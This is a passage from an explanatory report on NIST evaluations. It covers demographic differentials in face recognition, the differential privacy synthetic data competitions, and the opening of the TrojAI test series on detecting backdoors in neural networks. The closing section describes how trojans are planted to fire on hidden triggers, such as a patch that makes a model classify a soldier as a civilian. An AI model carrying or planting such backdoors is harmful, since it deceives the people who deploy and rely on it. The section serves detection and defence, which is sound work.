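| 1.4 (the gate's setting) | 0.0001 | 0.5% | 0.01 | 0.4% |
| 1.6 | 0.000001 | 2.0% | 0.0001 | 1.5% |

The gate's main problem is that it lets in 100 times as many impostors from group B as from group A. It wrongly rejects people in group B slightly less often. If the researcher fixes the false match rate at 0.0001 for each group, group A gets a threshold of 1.4 and group B gets 1.6. The published comparison would then show equal false match rates, with false non-match rates of 0.5% for group A and 1.5% for group B. Readers would mistakenly conclude that the gate wrongly rejects people in group B three times as often.

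Grother and colleagues found this mistake in most academic studies, including some about demographics. NIST had evidence of the underlying problem by 2011, when O'Toole and Phillips showed in a NIST report that the threshold needed for a false positive rate of 0.001 changed with the demographic make-up of the people compared.

A gate could use separate thresholds only if it knew each traveller's group beforehand. Grother and colleagues considered and discounted thresholds tailored to individual users, but listed a higher threshold for everyone as a possible remedy. In the example, raising the gate's threshold to 1.6 would cut group B's false matches to 100 per million attempts, but would also reject about four times as many genuine travellers in both groups.

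A threshold that works for one kind of photograph may also fail for another. NIST set its thresholds using mugshots, and a few algorithms, including one from the Chinese company SenseTime, then had high false match rates for nearly every group on application photos. An operator who relied on the vendor's threshold could have the same problem without noticing.

### What NIST found

The main result was that false positive rates differed far more between groups, often by factors of 10 to more than 100, than false negative rates, which usually varied by factors of less than 3. Most algorithms showed some difference between groups, but its size varied widely. Grother and colleagues therefore refused to average across algorithms, which they compared to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. A buyer normally uses only one algorithm and needs to know how that one performs.

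With the application photos, false match rates were usually lowest for people born in Eastern Europe and highest for people born in East Africa, West Africa and East Asia. When the Imperial algorithm compared photos of different people of the same sex and country, it falsely matched 46 pairs per million for Polish faces and 2,400 per million for Vietnamese faces, about fifty times as many. Rates for East African faces were often 100 times the target. Grother and colleagues likened this loss of security to replacing a four-digit PIN with a two-digit one.

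Almost all the algorithms had their highest false match rate on Somali faces, which seemed odd enough that the researchers checked the data for mistakes. One possibility was that some people appeared in the database under two identities, so that correct matches would count as false ones. But rates were also high when the algorithms compared Somalis with Ethiopians, and probably few people were registered under both nationalities. The sample was fairly small but gave 1.7 million comparisons. Many of the Somali women wore headscarves that left only the face visible, but the men almost never wore headwear and had high rates too. The researchers did not settle on a cause.

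The researchers used the mugshots to compare false match rates by race within the United States, setting each algorithm's threshold so that the rate for white men was 0.0001. American Indians had the highest rates, and rates were also elevated for Black and Asian people. The Imperial algorithm's rate for American Indian women was 68 times its rate for white men, and its rate for American Indian men was 47 times as high, for reasons that are unknown.

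Women generally had two to five times as many false positives as men, though the gap was smaller in mugshots. False positive rates were also higher for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults. These effects combine, and for a cluster of algorithms the rate for West African women was about 0.003, roughly 100 times the target of 0.00003.

#### Algorithms from China

Some algorithms from Chinese developers reversed the usual pattern, with false match rates for East Asian faces that were close to the target and sometimes lower than for white faces. These results rule out the idea that East Asian faces are inherently harder to tell apart. A likely explanation is that the developers trained their algorithms on many more East Asian faces, and NIST called the results "an encouraging sign" for more diverse training data.

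The detailed results support that explanation only in part. Yitu, a Shanghai company, had said in 2017 that its training data included about a billion photographs of Chinese nationals, and its algorithm did have low false match rates for East Asians. But its rates were also near the target in West Africa, which photographs of Chinese people do not obviously explain. Grother and colleagues found that other accurate Chinese algorithms, such as those from DeepGlint and SenseTime, had elevated rates for East Asians. Algorithms that the researchers believed came from India and Bangladesh had no corresponding advantage on South Asian faces. NIST had not trained any of the algorithms, so it could not test the explanation by varying the training data.

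#### False negatives and the camera

Differences in false negative rates between groups depended on the type of photograph. In mugshots, Black people had the lowest false non-match rates of the four racial groups, and Asians and American Indians had higher ones. In border crossing photos, people born in Africa and the Caribbean tended to have the highest rates. Difficulty recognising dark-skinned people does not by itself explain these results, because it should have appeared in both sets of photographs.

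Image quality is a better explanation. Police take mugshots under standard lighting, which the FBI and NIST designed in the 1990s for both dark and light skin. Border officers photograph travellers quickly, often against bright backgrounds, and the researchers saw that dark-skinned travellers were underexposed. They did not measure brightness or contrast, so they had not tested underexposure as a cause. They also warned that the mugshot result might partly reflect the time between each person's two photographs, because ageing strongly affects false non-matches.

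The best algorithms rarely failed to match two photographs of the same person, even with photographs taken at the border. The most accurate, from VisionLabs, had a false non-match rate above 1% only for Liberian and Somali women under 45, and for them it was below 1.4%. Better photography would reduce these errors further, and a second attempt often fixes them. Neither does much to reduce false positives, which also appeared in the high-quality photographs.

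#### Searches

Grother and colleagues published the first results on demographic differentials in one-to-many search. They built mugshot galleries of up to 1.6 million people in which only one demographic trait varied. One gallery, for example, was half white men and half white women, all aged 20 to 40. Most algorithms had similar differentials in search and verification, and NIST singled out the high rate of false positives for Black women.

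Some search algorithms had no detectable false positive differential. They included one from the Japanese company NEC that was, on many measures, the most accurate NIST had ever evaluated, and others from Idemia, Toshiba, Aware, Tevian and RealNetworks. A search algorithm can use information from the whole gallery, while a verification algorithm has only two photographs to compare. A search algorithm could, for example, require a higher score for a match when many enrolled people resemble the person in the new photograph. The false positive rates of the algorithms with no detectable differential also barely rose with the size of the gallery, which suggests that they did more than compare the photograph with each enrolled person in turn.

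The finding of "no detectable differential" applies only to the groups in these search tests, which compared Black and white Americans and men and women, all young adults in good mugshots. The tests did not include East Asians, American Indians, children or anyone over 40, and several of these groups had some of the largest differentials in verification.

### How it differs from Gender Shades

Much of the public argument about biased face recognition went back to *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru. It tested how accurately three commercial systems classified the sex of the people in 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from African and European countries. Two of the systems were wrong about darker-skinned women almost 35% of the time, while all three were wrong about lighter-skinned men less than 1% of the time.

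Those systems classified faces rather than recognising them. A classifier assigns one photograph to a category that its developer built in, such as "female". A recognition algorithm compares two photographs, usually of people whose images it has not processed before. It has no such built-in categories, but the age, sex and race of both people affect the result. Grother and colleagues objected that the public had treated the findings about classifiers as evidence about recognition, and asked anyone reporting on bias to say which kind of algorithm they mean.

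The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that face recognition is free of bias. Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of ‘bias’ in facial biometrics* reported both NIST's caution about the earlier research and its confirmation that accuracy differed between groups. Grother and colleagues called the MIT work a cautionary tale because it had shown that group membership can matter a lot and that developers vary widely. In NIST's test, even middling algorithms had false non-match rates at least ten times lower than the 35% error rate in *Gender Shades*. But the relative gap between groups could be larger, at a hundredfold for false matches compared with roughly fortyfold in *Gender Shades*.

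### Two readings of the same numbers

The industry and its allies emphasised the best algorithms. In *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, pointed to 17 leading verification algorithms with false negative rates of at most 0.49% for Black women and 0.85% for white men. ITIF concluded that the most accurate algorithms had no significant bias, though it conceded that most algorithms performed better on men and on people with lighter skin.

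These figures measure false negatives, the error on which groups differed least, and they are compatible with a serious false positive problem. If an algorithm gives higher similarity scores to all pairs of Black faces, then at a fixed threshold it will produce fewer false non-matches and more false matches for Black people. A Florida Institute of Technology study that Grother and colleagues cited had found that combination in mugshots. So a low false negative rate for Black women may come from the same shift in scores that makes it easier to mistake one Black woman for another. ITIF's conclusion fits the best search algorithms well, but Imperial's verification algorithm, though among the more accurate, had a fiftyfold gap between Polish and Vietnamese faces.

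The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, argued that the technology performed far better across groups than press reports had suggested, and stressed the low error rates and the difference from *Gender Shades*. The argument has some merit, since a system with a false match rate of 0.0024 still stops 99.76% of impostors, and few people ever try to unlock a stranger's phone. But Grother and colleagues reported error rates because success rates close to 100% are hard to interpret. They noted that a fall in the success rate from 98.5% to 97% looks minor but doubles the number of errors. Even a very small false match rate can produce many false matches in a search of a large database.

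Privacy SOS, a blog of the American Civil Liberties Union's Massachusetts branch, called NIST's results a best case because NIST had used standardised photographs, such as mugshots and visa portraits. Police also search with stills from surveillance cameras, and Privacy SOS expected the disparities to be worse with those.

Grother and colleagues had anticipated the complaint in their report. They quoted an earlier criticism that NIST's tests "don't translate to everyday scenarios" and gave three answers. They had found demographic effects even in high-quality images, especially in false positives. They had also included lower-quality border crossing photos. Finally, many government uses rely on good portraits, because agencies have worked for years to make photographers follow standards.

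This is a good answer for passports, visas and mugshots, but it doesn't settle the question of surveillance, because NIST used no video stills or images from the internet and said its results did not cover them. The border photos suggest that the critics were right about false negatives, which rose and followed a different pattern as image quality fell. The test could not show whether gaps in false positives also widen in poor images.

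Privacy SOS also noted that Amazon had not submitted Rekognition, its face recognition service. Amazon said nobody could download the service and test it outside Amazon's cloud. NIST can't compel a company to take part, so the most widely discussed product may be missing from the results. Grother and colleagues also left out the effect of the camera and the rate at which systems fail to take a usable photograph. They recommended that each system's owner test its algorithm on its own images, perhaps with a laboratory's help.

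### From a test to a standard

Grother and colleagues observed that nobody had formally specified how large a differential was tolerable for any biometric application. They suggested that a standard might weigh the consequences of errors, which differ between unlocking a phone and deciding a deportation case. Setting such a limit would also require choosing between definitions of fairness that can conflict.

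Standards committees worked on the narrower problem of how to express the gap between groups. An algorithm tested on dozens of groups has dozens of error rates, but buyers want one number. Scientists at Idiap, a Swiss research institute, had proposed a "fairness discrepancy rate", and NIST had proposed an "inequity rate". In July 2022 NIST published a draft report, NISTIR 8429, that compared such measures. NIST found none perfectly suited to the purpose, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*.

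Ratios of very small error rates can mislead. An algorithm that wrongly rejects 0.01% of one group and 0.1% of another has a ratio of 10, while one that wrongly rejects 5% of each has a perfect ratio of 1, even though both groups fare better with the first. Howard (2022), in slides for a NIST conference, gave the extreme case of an algorithm with a false match rate of 100% for every group, which would match anybody with anybody and still count as very fair.

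NIST's preferred measure was the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. For *n* groups, the geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product of their rates. Suppose three groups have false match rates of 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001. Their geometric mean is 0.0001, so the measure is 10. Dividing by the ordinary mean would give only 2.7, because the worst group's rate pulls that mean up to 0.00037.

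In the 2022 results, this measure was between 1 (parity) and 2 for almost all algorithms' false non-matches. For false matches it ranged from just over 6 to more than 300, so even the lowest score was far from parity. Biometric Update reported that bias had fallen since 2019 but that it was hard to tell by how much. The same article covered Corsight AI, a company that announced equal false match rates for Black and white men and women and called this progress against claims of bias. Its score on NIST's measure was 1.01 for false non-matches but 20.63 for false matches, because NIST's comparison also includes other regions and age groups. The company's claim and NIST's score can both be true, so it is useful to ask which groups a vendor has compared.

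The international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10, followed in October 2024. Biometric Update's *International standard for biometric bias measurement unanimously approved* named Yevgeniy Sirotin and John Howard as its editors. Both were from the Maryland Test Facility, a laboratory that works with the Department of Homeland Security. In the evaluation ISO (2024) describes, testers choose the demographic variables, generate the comparisons, select a threshold, calculate the gap between groups and its uncertainty, and report all of this along with how the system manages its threshold.

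For comparing two groups, the standard provides both a difference and a ratio, which can give very different impressions. False match rates of 0.0001 and 0.01 differ by less than one percentage point, but the second is 100 times the first. A vendor might prefer to quote the difference and a critic the ratio. For more than two groups, the standard includes NIST's preferred measure and one based on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality.

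Calculating the uncertainty is important because small tests can't detect small rates. If a tester makes *n* independent impostor comparisons and sees no false matches, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. To show that a group's rate is below 0.00003, a tester needs at least 100,000 comparisons with no false matches, and more if the same photographs recur. NIST had enough data to do this for many groups, but a police department that followed NIST's advice to test its own system might not.

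ISO/IEC 19795-10 covers measurement and reporting. It doesn't explain how to find the cause of a gap, and it excludes systems that estimate gender, age or emotion, so an evaluator could not use it to repeat *Gender Shades*. Buyers must still decide how large a gap to accept, as with NIST's robot tests.

iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 19795-10* (2024) lists the standard as due for revision from 20 January 2025, less than four months after publication. DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI 19795-10* lists the new project under the ISO/IEC working group on biometric testing.

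NIST has since renamed its programme the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) and moved tasks such as age estimation into a separate one. In 2019, Grother and colleagues admitted that developers took part mainly to lower their overall false negative rates, and promised to report results in a way that would push developers towards equal false positive rates. The FRTE results table, which NIST last updated on 5 March 2025, does this for verification algorithms. It divides people into 50 groups (five regions, five age groups and two sexes) and compares only people in the same group, at a threshold that gives each algorithm an overall false match rate of 0.00003. For each algorithm, NIST lists the best and worst groups' rates, the ratio between them, the worst rate divided by the geometric mean, and the Gini coefficient. Other columns compare women with men, people over 65 with young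 adults, and several regions with Eastern Europe.

A buyer may still have to trade equality for accuracy, and the better choice depends on how the algorithm will be used. Howard took 127 algorithms from NIST's 2019 data and removed every one that another algorithm beat on both accuracy and equality, which left nine. One of the nine, from the Chinese company Intellifusion, had a false non-match rate of 0.38% and an inequality score of 0.37, where lower is fairer. Another, from the ride-hailing company DiDi, had a lower false non-match rate of 0.22% but a higher inequality score of 0.54.

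NIST still calls its summary measures drafts. The table covers only verification, and NIST cautions that search algorithms need separate tests if they do more than compare one pair of faces at a time.

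## Privacy: NIST's synthetic data competitions of 2018 and 2019

In its synthetic data competitions of 2018 and 2019, NIST asked teams to prove mathematically that their software protected privacy, and then measured how useful the resulting data were. It required proof because privacy is harder to test from a system's output than face recognition is. NIST knew which photographs showed the same person, so it could count a face recognition algorithm's mistakes, but a dataset that looks anonymous today may expose someone years later, when somebody compares it with newer data.

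The competitions grew out of NIST's work for the emergency services. Police and fire departments publish detailed records, which researchers use to study problems such as local violence. *Challenge Design and Lessons Learned from the 2018 Differential Privacy Challenges* (Ridgeway, Theofanos and colleagues, 2021) reports that one Dallas police dataset had about 602,000 entries and included information that identified officers, victims and suspects. Deleting the names is not enough, because someone can identify people by combining the remaining details with other data, which is called a linkage attack. In 2001, researchers identified 35% of the victims in an Illinois homicide database by comparing it with Social Security death records. Agencies can also blank out or blur some fields, but then it is usually impossible to tell how much privacy is left.

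### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, measures the privacy loss from a publication. It is a property of the procedure that produces the publication, such as a program that adds random noise to a table, not of the published data. The definition compares what the procedure would publish from a dataset with and without one person's record. If each possible result is almost as likely with the record as without it, the publication reveals very little about that record.

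Let *M* be the procedure, *D* and *D*′ two datasets that differ by one record, and *S* any set of possible outputs. *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every choice of *D*, *D*′ and *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. Suppose an attacker thinks there is an even chance that a certain woman's record is in the dataset. If δ is zero, the last column gives the highest estimate that the publication could justify:

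| ε | e^ε | Attacker's estimate can rise from 50% to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 57% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

These are upper limits, and a real attacker may learn much less. But at ε = 8 the guarantee alone does not prevent an attacker from becoming nearly certain.

Delta (δ) allows for a small probability that the limit set by ε fails. According to *DPSyn* (Li, Zhang and Wang, 2021), an account by the team that came second, the competition rules capped δ at 1/*N*², where *N* is the number of records. In the last round the cap was about 2 × 10⁻¹², or one in 500 billion.

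A common way to satisfy the definition is to add noise to counts. Adding or removing one record changes a count by at most 1, so the noise only has to hide a difference of 1. The standard method, the Laplace mechanism, uses noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 1.4 at ε = 1 and 14 at ε = 0.1. An error of 14 hardly matters in a count of 50,000 but is nearly three times a count of 5.

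Practitioners call ε the privacy budget because every table they publish from the same data uses up some of it. If 100 tables share a budget of ε = 1 equally, each gets 0.01, and the noise in every count grows to about 141. If practitioners allow a tiny δ, they can use a different kind of noise and tighter accounting, which reduce the noise to about 75. Anyone can then process the noisy tables further without weakening the privacy guarantee.

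Differential privacy does not stop people from drawing conclusions about an individual from general patterns. If published data show that most fires in a district start in old wiring, an insurer may charge a resident more even if that resident's record was never in the data. Li and colleagues explain that information about a person can still leak through correlation, but that using the person's own record is not the cause.

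### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones. To protect privacy, a program adds noise as it builds a statistical model of the real data, then uses the model to generate records of invented people. Analysts can work with these records in their usual software, as they would with the original data.

Producing synthetic data is harder than publishing a few noisy tables, because the producer does not know what analysts will ask and has to preserve every pattern that might interest them. Too much noise makes the synthetic records unlike the real population, while too little may reveal information about real people. NIST stated in its *2018 Differential Privacy Synthetic Data Challenge* that the output of a generator proven to be differentially private will not contain "any information that can be traced back to specific individuals".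 That claim is too strong, because differential privacy limits what the output can reveal about a person but does not eliminate it.

### From papers to code

NIST began with a contest for ideas, the Unlinkable Data Challenge, which accepted papers from May to August 2018. Thirty-two teams registered, but they submitted only 11 papers, of which four met the minimum requirements. HeroX, the company that ran the contest, attributed this mainly to the difficulty of the problem and how few people understood differential privacy. Experts judged the papers, and the public voted for its own favourites among the four finalists.

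The coding competition followed in three rounds, or "matches", between October 2018 and May 2019. NIST made the task harder by adding a new measure of usefulness each time:

| | Match 1 | Match 2 | Match 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | San Francisco fire department calls | San Francisco fire department calls | 1940 US census |
| Columns | 32 | 32 | 98 |
| ε on the leaderboard | 10, 1, 0.1 | 1, 0.1, 0.01 | 8, 1, 0.3 |
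| Measures of usefulness | Marginals | Marginals, conjunctions | Marginals, conjunctions, income |
| Winning score (out of 1,000,000) | 781,953 | 748,427 | 902,307 |

The winning scores do not show progress from match to match, because the data, the values of ε and the measures all changed.

In the first stage of each match, teams received sample data that was treated as public. They uploaded synthetic versions, as often as every four hours, and saw their scores on a public leaderboard. In the second stage, invited teams submitted their programs, and the organisers ran them on sequestered data. For the last match, the sample came from Colorado. The final data came from Arizona, which had a similar population, and Vermont, which had a very different one, so a program that fitted Colorado too closely would do badly on Vermont.

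Between 80 and 107 people registered for each match, but only 15 to 20 competed. The organisers had expected more, since a typical contest of this kind attracts about 50 data scientists.

### Three measures of usefulness

The *k*-marginal score measures how well the synthetic data reproduce the combinations of values in *k* columns. The competition used three columns at a time, such as age, occupation and city. The scoring program picks the columns at random, divides long numerical scales into ranges, and calculates the share of records with each combination. It then adds up the absolute differences between the real and synthetic shares. If the sum is *s*, the score is 1,000,000 × (1 − *s*/2).

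Here is the calculation for a single column with three possible values:

| Housing | Real share | Synthetic share | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Rents | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Other | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The differences add up to 0.2, so the score is 1,000,000 × (1 − 0.1) = 900,000, which means 10% of the synthetic records are in the wrong row. In the last match, the program averaged this score over 100 random sets of three columns. Teams could not prepare for particular sets because they did not know which of the 152,096 possible sets the program would pick.

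The *k*-marginal score is not very sensitive to small groups. If the synthetic data leave out a group that makes up 0.1% of the population and spread its share over other groups, the score falls by only 1,000 points.

The second measure, higher-order conjunctions, penalises such omissions much more heavily. The scoring program generates 300 random rules that each cover many columns, such as "aged 20 to 43, in one of these six occupations, and paying less than $30 in rent". For each rule, it takes the natural logarithm of the ratio between the share of real records that satisfy the rule and the share of synthetic ones. It then calculates the root mean square of these logarithms, Δ, and the score is 1,000,000 × (1 − Δ/ln 1000), with a minimum of zero. If the synthetic share were double the real share for every rule, Δ would be 0.69 and the score about 900,000, whether the groups made up 0.1%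 of the real records or 10%.

For the census data, NIST added a measure based on a realistic use. Half of it compared each city's income inequality, measured by the Gini index, in the real and synthetic data. The other half ranked the cities by the pay gap between men and women in each dataset and compared the rankings. The measure made up a third of the final score, although it depended only on sex, city and wages, three of the 98 columns.

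### Checking privacy by reading

All three measures reward similarity to the original data, so an exact copy would get a perfect score without protecting anyone's privacy. McKenna, Miklau and Sheldon (2021) pointed out in *Winning the NIST Contest* that a team could have topped the provisional leaderboard this way. Although NIST could score usefulness by running code, it needed people to check privacy.

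A tester could run a program many times on two datasets that differ by one record and compare how often each output appears. This can expose a violation of differential privacy but can't rule one out, because the inequality must hold for every such pair of datasets and every set of outputs. A breach with a probability of one in 500 billion would almost never appear in testing, and several of the programs took around ten minutes to run once.

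NIST recruited ten experts from universities, companies and government to check the teams' proofs of privacy. During the leaderboard stage, at least three of them looked over each proof in a weekly half-hour call. A team that passed had its score multiplied by 1,000, which kept entries without an approved proof from filling the top of the leaderboard. Before the final scoring, two reviewers read each team's source code, documentation and proof, and the whole panel decided whether the team passed. In Match 2, nine teams reached this stage and six passed, four of them only after discussion by the full panel.

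John Gardner's entry, submitted under the name Gardn999, shows why the experts had to read the code. His program got exactly the same score every time it ran, which looked suspicious because a differentially private program has to behave randomly. The panel examined the code and passed it. Other entries whose scores also seemed not to vary failed the review.

The reviewers also made mistakes. They once mistook a piece of code for a violation because a function had a misleading name, and some programs were so complicated that the experts struggled to find and explain every problem. They were checking for an honest attempt without significant errors, which is a lower standard than a proof that the code is correct. Although the ε in the results is mathematically exact, the evidence that the software satisfies it is therefore a few people's careful reading of the code. NIST had been able to evaluate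 face recognition algorithms without examining their code, but it could not do so here.

### The results and the winning method

These are the results of the last match. The errors, which McKenna and colleagues reported, average the three measures on a scale where 0 is perfect:

| Team | Method | Final score | Error at ε = 0.3 | Error at ε = 1 | Error at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMcKenna | Marginals and graphical model | 902,307 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
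| DPSyn | Marginals | 870,097 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| PrivBayes | Graphical model | 823,513 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Gardn999 | Marginals | 768,802 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| UCLANESL | Neural networks | 541,494 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

The team that had won the first two matches did not enter the third, so the table doesn't show how its method would have done on census data.

Strong privacy reduced the winner's accuracy surprisingly little. Raising ε from 0.3 to 8 loosens the limit on the ratio of probabilities from 1.35 to 2,981, but it reduced the winner's error only from 0.13 to 0.08. There is little noise at ε = 8, so most of the remaining error probably came from patterns that the method never measured. Each dataset had more than 200,000 records, and the same noise would distort a smaller town's data more.

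Ryan McKenna's winning program worked in three steps, which McKenna and colleagues call select, measure and generate. It first selected which marginals to measure. A marginal is a table of counts for a few columns, such as the number of men and women in and out of the labour force. The census data had thousands of possible pairs of columns, and measuring them all would have left too little of the privacy budget for each. McKenna used the public Colorado data to find which columns were most closely related, and the program kept a set of pairs that connected all the columns in a tree. It also measured some groups of three columns, including sex, city and wages.

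The program then counted the sequestered records in each selected table and added random noise to every count. It gave the table for sex, city and wages up to eight times the weight of an ordinary one, so its counts were more accurate.

The last step resolves contradictions between the noisy tables. McKenna and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 census records and deliberately heavy noise. One noisy table gave the number of women in the labour force as −21, when the true number was 23. Two others put the number of people outside the labour force at 443 and 458. The program fits a graphical model, a compact description of how the columns depend on each other, that comes as close as possible to all the noisy tables. The model changed −21 to 0 and settled on 437 people outside the labour force. Although the tables now agreed, the true number was 347. Overall, the model's tables were still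 closer to the truth than the noisy ones. The program then generates artificial records that match the model.

The neural network method came last by a wide margin. UCLANESL, a team from IBM and the University of California, Los Angeles, used a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates records and another classifies them as real or generated. Each round of training uses some of the privacy budget, and training has to stop when the budget runs out. Bowen and Snoke (2019) suspected in *Comparative Study of Differentially Private Synthetic Data Algorithms* that the network was not yet fully trained at that point. According to Li and colleagues, a proposal for a network of this kind had won first place in the contest for papers. Judges can't easily see such a problem from a paper, which is a good argument for making contestants run their code.

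### Did the ranking hold?

NIST gave Bowen and Snoke the teams' synthetic datasets to score in other ways. One of their tests trains a classifier to tell real records from synthetic ones, on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation). At ε = 1 on the census data, with a decision tree as the classifier, RMcKenna scored 0.56, DPSyn 0.90 and the other three at least 0.98. RMcKenna also led on most of the other tests of overall resemblance. These results support its first-place finish, although a classifier could still identify much of its data as synthetic.

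The ranking did not hold when Bowen and Snoke ran two regressions typical of social science. They measured how much the confidence intervals from the synthetic and real data overlapped, where 1 is a perfect match. In one regression, at ε = 1, the overlap was 0.63 for PrivBayes and only 0.30 for RMcKenna, the lowest of the five. A few bad synthetic datasets may have lowered RMcKenna's score, since its overlap was 0.67 at ε = 8. No team was consistently best, and Gardn999, fourth in the competition, had the highest overlap in both regressions at ε = 8. Some of UCLANESL's datasets were unusable because everyone in them had the same value for the outcome.

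RMcKenna and DPSyn both reserved extra privacy budget for sex, city and wages because they knew NIST would score those columns. Gardn999 looked for strong correlations across all the columns, which probably helped with questions that nobody had announced. McKenna and colleagues agreed that designing for the evaluation criteria was an important reason for the top two teams' success. NIST's scores are therefore good evidence about the three things NIST measured, but weaker evidence about how useful the data would be to a researcher with a different question. Bowen and Snoke recommended using several measures and testing a wider range of ε than in Match 2, where the scores barely changed from one value to the next.

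### What the contestants and NIST learned

Li and colleagues praised the competition but thought the results often depended more on how well a team exploited background knowledge than on its algorithm. They spent much of their time on what they called marginal engineering. For instance, the census column for detailed race allowed 621 codes, but public documentation showed that only 238 were in use. Dropping the rest left fewer counts to add noise to. They suggested that future contests use artificial test data generated by a public process, so that every team would start with the same knowledge.

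A later experiment suggests that the algorithm mattered too. McKenna and colleagues built a version of the winning program that uses some of its privacy budget to choose marginals from the private data, instead of relying on the Colorado data. It did almost as well as the original and would still have won. The comparison is imperfect because this version also gave special treatment to sex, city and wages. Ridgeway and colleagues preferred real data because real people's characteristics are correlated in ways that a good method can use and that random data may lack.

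The competition also provided evidence on a theoretical dispute. Researchers had proved that, for some datasets, no efficient program can produce private synthetic data that preserve even the relationships between pairs of columns. Some took such results to mean that the whole approach was unpromising. Li and colleagues replied that the proofs concern the worst possible datasets, which may be nothing like a census. The competition scores support their argument, but only for two kinds of data.

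NIST called the competition the first clear benchmark of competing approaches to differential privacy. That may be an overstatement, since Bowen and Snoke mention an earlier academic benchmark, DPBench, from 2016. But a comparison by a neutral organiser is more credible than one by a method's inventors, who can choose settings that favour it.

Most of NIST's own lessons concerned how privacy was checked. Ridgeway and colleagues recommended letting reviewers question the teams, as in academic peer review, and letting teams fix small bugs. They also wanted automated tests as a second check on the experts. One obstacle to such tests is that research software often crashes on unusual input. A crash can reveal something about the data and so counts as a violation, but it is not the kind of flaw a contest is meant to find. They also proposed giving each match three months, because the experts had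 been reviewing one match while preparing the next.

### Maps, guidelines and a test bed

The 2018 rules protected single records, which gives weaker protection to people whose data spans several records. Each row of the San Francisco data described one vehicle's response to a call, so an emergency that drew three vehicles would fill three rows. At ε = 1 per row, the limit on the ratio of probabilities is e³, or about 20, for all three rows, compared with about 2.7 for one.

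NIST took up this problem in the Differential Privacy Temporal Map Challenge, which began in October 2020. DrivenData's *Meet the Winners of the Differential Privacy Temporal Map Challenge* explains that the challenge used data about places and times, in which one person could contribute a sequence of events. The first of three rounds used emergency calls in Baltimore. Teams developed their programs on data from 2019, and NIST evaluated them on data from 2016 and 2020. A team with members from the National University of Singapore and Alibaba won the last round, according to DrivenData and HeroX (2021). The challenge's prizes totaled $161,000.

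The most practical result was a comparison with a method many government agencies already use, publishing a random sample of their records. According to DrivenData's *Differential Privacy Temporal Map Challenge*, the best programs in the last round produced records that were both more private and more accurate than such samples. DrivenData ran the contest and had an interest in its success, but the comparison is useful because an agency will want to know whether a new method beats its current one.

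NIST also held a side contest for better measures of usefulness, a sensible response to the weakness that Bowen and Snoke had found. HeroX's *Congratulations to the Better Meter Stick for Differential Privacy Challenge Winners!* lists Ninghui Li of the DPSyn team among the winners of the $5,000 first prize. After the main contest, NIST and outside experts helped teams turn their programs into better-documented software that others could use.

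By then large technology companies and the Census Bureau were using differential privacy, and buyers needed a way to judge vendors' claims. A vendor might guarantee, for example, that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database, and NIST warned that a lack of standards made such claims hard to compare. NIST released draft guidelines in December 2023, in response to President Biden's executive order on AI. The final version, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025; NIST SP 800-226), followed on 6 March 2025. Joseph Near, its first author, was one of the experts who advised on the 2018 competition. The guidelines arrange what an evaluator should consider in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describe hazards that can undermine a guarantee, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and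 Technology adopted guidelines for evaluating differential privacy*.

NIST (2025) intended the guidelines for readers of all backgrounds, including policymakers and business owners. They can ask a vendor what ε and δ are and whether the guarantee covers a person or only a single record. They will usually still need an expert to tell them whether the software provides that guarantee. In January 2025, NIST also announced a test bed for privacy-enhancing technologies, which include differential privacy.

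## Hidden backdoors: the TrojAI test series

Nobody can check a neural network by reading its source code, as experts could with the programs in NIST's privacy competitions, because its behaviour depends on millions of numbers that mean little to a human reader. An attacker with access to a model before delivery can therefore hide a trojan in it, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a traffic sign model that might read ordinary stop signs correctly but mistake a stop sign with a yellow square on it for a speed limit sign.

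A buyer is unlikely to find such a trojan with an ordinary accuracy test. If none of the 10,000 photographs in the test shows a stop sign with a yellow square, the model can still get a perfect score. The buyer usually can't inspect the training data either, since many organisations buy finished models or adapt ones published online. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives a military example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their uniforms but classifies anyone wearing a certain patch as a civilian.

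IARPA presented its TrojAI programme to possible contractors in February 2019, called for proposals in May and began the work in 2020. IARPA wanted software that could examine a finished model and estimate whether it contained a trojan. Teams led by ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International built the detectors. NIST ran the tests, with help from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratory.

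### How the test worked

NIST had millions of photographs of real people for its face recognition test, but the TrojAI testers had to create their test data, and each item was an entire trained model. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) count 19,264 models, about half of them trojaned. The testers set aside another 28,235 that either did not meet the accuracy criteria or were surplus.

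Each round of the test went through the same steps:

1. The testers trained many models for one kind of task and planted trojans in about half.
2. They divided the models into three sets. They published the training set with the answers and kept the test and holdout sets secret.
3. Each team developed a detector on the training set and sent it to NIST, packaged with all the software it needed.
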